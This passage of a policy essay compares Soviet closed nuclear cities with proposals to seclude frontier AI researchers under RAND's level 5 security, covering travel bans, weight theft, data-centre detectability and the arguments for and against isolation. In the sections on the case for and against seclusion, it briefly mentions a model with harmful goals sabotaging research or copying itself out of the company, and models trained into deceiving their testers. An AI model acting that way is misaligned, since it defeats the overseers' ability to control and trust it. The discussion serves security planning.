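Citizenship would be a harder problem for the United States than it was for the Soviet Union. Soviet officials kept their German specialists out of weapons design, but they had enough Soviet physicists to do the work. Under RAND's level 5, only people cleared by a single country would have access to some ideas, with no routine sharing with foreign staff. But Hendrycks and colleagues say a large share of the researchers in an American compound would have to be Chinese nationals. The government would have to relax the rule or do without many of the people it had built the compound for.

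The Soviet authorities also made exceptions for talented researchers such as Sakharov. An AI company would face similar pressure to excuse its best researchers, who would usually know the most.

### Travel, pay and the choice to leave

A travel ban does little to stop someone who wants to reveal an idea, as the European Court of Human Rights pointed out in the Russian cases. It is more useful for stopping a researcher from taking a job abroad.

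China appears to want both kinds of protection. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), Bloomberg links China's concern to the American company Meta buying the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal the Chinese government later forced Meta to undo. In that case, China feared losing people and a company as well as information.

Bloomberg also suggests that ambitious researchers may now have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* likewise objects that the restrictions could drive away the people they are meant to keep. Some Soviet engineers in Lithuania avoided promotion so that the KGB would not look into their past. These engineers could not easily emigrate, but a Chinese student who has not yet joined a sensitive project may be able to. The published reports do not show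 how many such students have left, or whether the restrictions have prevented any leaks.

A government would struggle to win AI researchers over with Soviet-style privileges. Well-stocked shops helped keep people in Ozersk, but a leading AI researcher can already buy almost anything, and may have offers from several companies and countries. The government would therefore have to rely more on salaries, patriotism, force or access to computing power. Computing power might be the most persuasive, because researchers who want to work on the largest models have few places to do it.

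### A site that outsiders can see but not understand

A large data centre is at least as hard to hide as a uranium plant. If each chip and its cooling used one kilowatt, a site with two million chips would draw 2,000 megawatts, twice what the CIA's Charles Reeves estimated for the enrichment plant at Novouralsk. A developer could bury the data centre, but Hendrycks and colleagues say this could take three to five times as long, bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars and make later expansion very difficult.

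Power use would not reveal whether the chips were answering customers' questions or training a new model. It also would not show how good the training methods were, just as the CIA's knowledge of Novouralsk's electricity supply did not reveal its centrifuges. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, according to research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. At that rate, reaching the same performance would take an eighth of the computing after two years. A foreign analyst who missed a few improvements could badly underestimate the site.

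This weakens the claim that rivals would notice a secret project in time. Rivals would probably notice the building but could misjudge its purpose, or attack a harmless data centre by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a site and report only whether it was breaking an agreement. They call the idea speculative.

### Rival teams

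The Soviet Union had two rival weapons laboratories, whose designers could find each other's mistakes. A project that took most of a country's AI chips, like the one in *AI 2027*, would lose this advantage unless it set up competing teams of its own.

Rival AI teams could avoid duplicate tests like the Soviet bomb tests of 1962. One team could give another a copy of its model to examine, which would require little beyond computing time. But under RAND's level 5, people in the most sensitive compartments could not work across them. A reviewer with access to only one compartment might miss a fault in how the parts worked together. Someone with access to every compartment would be a valuable target for spies, a risk the Soviet Union accepted with its senior designers.

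### What a thief could take

To steal plutonium, someone has to carry it away, and an inventory may show that it is missing. A trained AI model is a large set of numbers called weights, which a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. The copy works immediately if the thief has enough chips to run it. Chips, like plutonium, have to be carried away to be stolen, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to uranium because governments can track them.

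The size of the weights makes them easier to protect. The draft level 5 standard would physically limit how fast data could leave the most secure area. Copying a two-terabyte model over a connection of one megabit per second would take about 185 days, but a page of notes on how to train it would get through in a fraction of a second.

People can also carry ideas out in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that some of the most important advances in AI are simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call. But a rival still needs computing power, data and engineers to use a leaked idea, as the Soviet Union needed plutonium plants to use Fuchs's information.

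Ideas also go out of date at very different speeds. Russia can ban people from travelling for five years after they last see secret papers. If the earlier trend continued, the computing needed for a given result would fall about 180-fold in that time, and much of what a researcher knew would be useless to a competitor. A basic idea could last much longer. Many AI systems still use the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.

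AI companies owe much to open publication. The transformer was described in a public paper in 2017, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of training models on human preferences the same year. Soviet weapons scientists also read foreign journals, but little work on warhead design was openly published. An isolated AI laboratory could go on reading other people's papers while publishing none of its own, but if every leading laboratory did this, they would all have less to read.

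AI companies also sell their models to the public, whereas Minsredmash's bomb plants had a single customer. Sales pay for research, but rivals can learn from a model's answers without meeting its designers. Thiergart and colleagues expect that as AI automates research, the best models will become more valuable for use inside the company than for sale. A company in that position would find isolation much easier.

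### The case for seclusion

Defenders of level 5 point to the strength of the attacker. Thiergart and colleagues plan for government-backed operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. An ordinary company cannot expect background checks and good passwords to stop such an operation. If its models could soon do most of the work of improving AI, one theft might give a hostile state years of progress, and nobody could take the knowledge back.

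Seclusion would also reduce the risk from insiders, the weakest point in other defences. The experts RAND consulted agreed that insiders and recruitment by spies were among the main risks to valuable ideas. Someone who lives and works on a guarded site has fewer chances to talk carelessly or meet a foreign agent. The Soviet experience offers some support for this, since Western analysts located the nuclear cities but often could not tell what was happening inside, while Tolkachev, in an open city, passed documents to the CIA for years.

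Soviet scientists also did original work in isolation, including the hydrogen bomb and the theory behind the tokamak. And an isolated network might protect the public from the AI itself. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a model with harmful goals could try to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company, and many of the barriers against spies would also hinder it.

Secure buildings and vetting programmes take years to set up, so a government that expects to need them has reason to start before the danger is obvious.

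### The case against it

Seclusion at Los Alamos did not stop Klaus Fuchs from giving the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Physical isolation does little to stop an insider with a political motive, and strict controls can create grievances among people who were loyal when they arrived.

Seclusion could also make AI less safe by hiding failures from people who could learn from them, as Soviet secrecy hid the Leningrad accident from the operators at Chernobyl. An AI company might discover that a training method made its models deceive their testers. To warn other companies properly, it would have to explain the method, which its own rules might classify as secret.

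Outside researchers can test a model that the public uses, but not one that never leaves a secure network. If the most capable models stay on such networks, the public could be judging AI by weaker systems while the company relied on its own staff to find faults in the stronger ones. RAND's measures include protection for whistleblowers starting at level 2, but at level 5 staff could not discuss protected ideas outside approved areas. A researcher might therefore be free to report a danger but unable to show an outside expert the evidence.

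Outside inspectors with security clearances could reduce this problem, but they would have to run their own tests and have the power to stop a project. Reading the company's reports would not be enough, since three Soviet authorities approved a faulty reactor design after its designers left the safety violations out of the paperwork. Without such inspectors, the danger from hidden failures would probably outweigh the benefit of secluding researchers, particularly since a company can restrict access to its model weights without controlling where people live.

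The experts in RAND's study mostly agreed that the strictest controls would be both expensive and effective, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth it. The Soviet case cannot settle that disagreement, because the USSR had no open weapons laboratory to compare with the closed ones. No AI developer has yet worked under full level 5 rules either, so nobody can say how much the rules would slow research or how many good researchers would refuse to work under them.

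A government might also find seclusion hard to end. People who have worked at a closed site still know its secrets when the emergency passes, so officials have reason to keep watching them, even though AI methods can become obsolete within months. The Soviet nuclear cities have stayed closed for decades after the emergency that created them.
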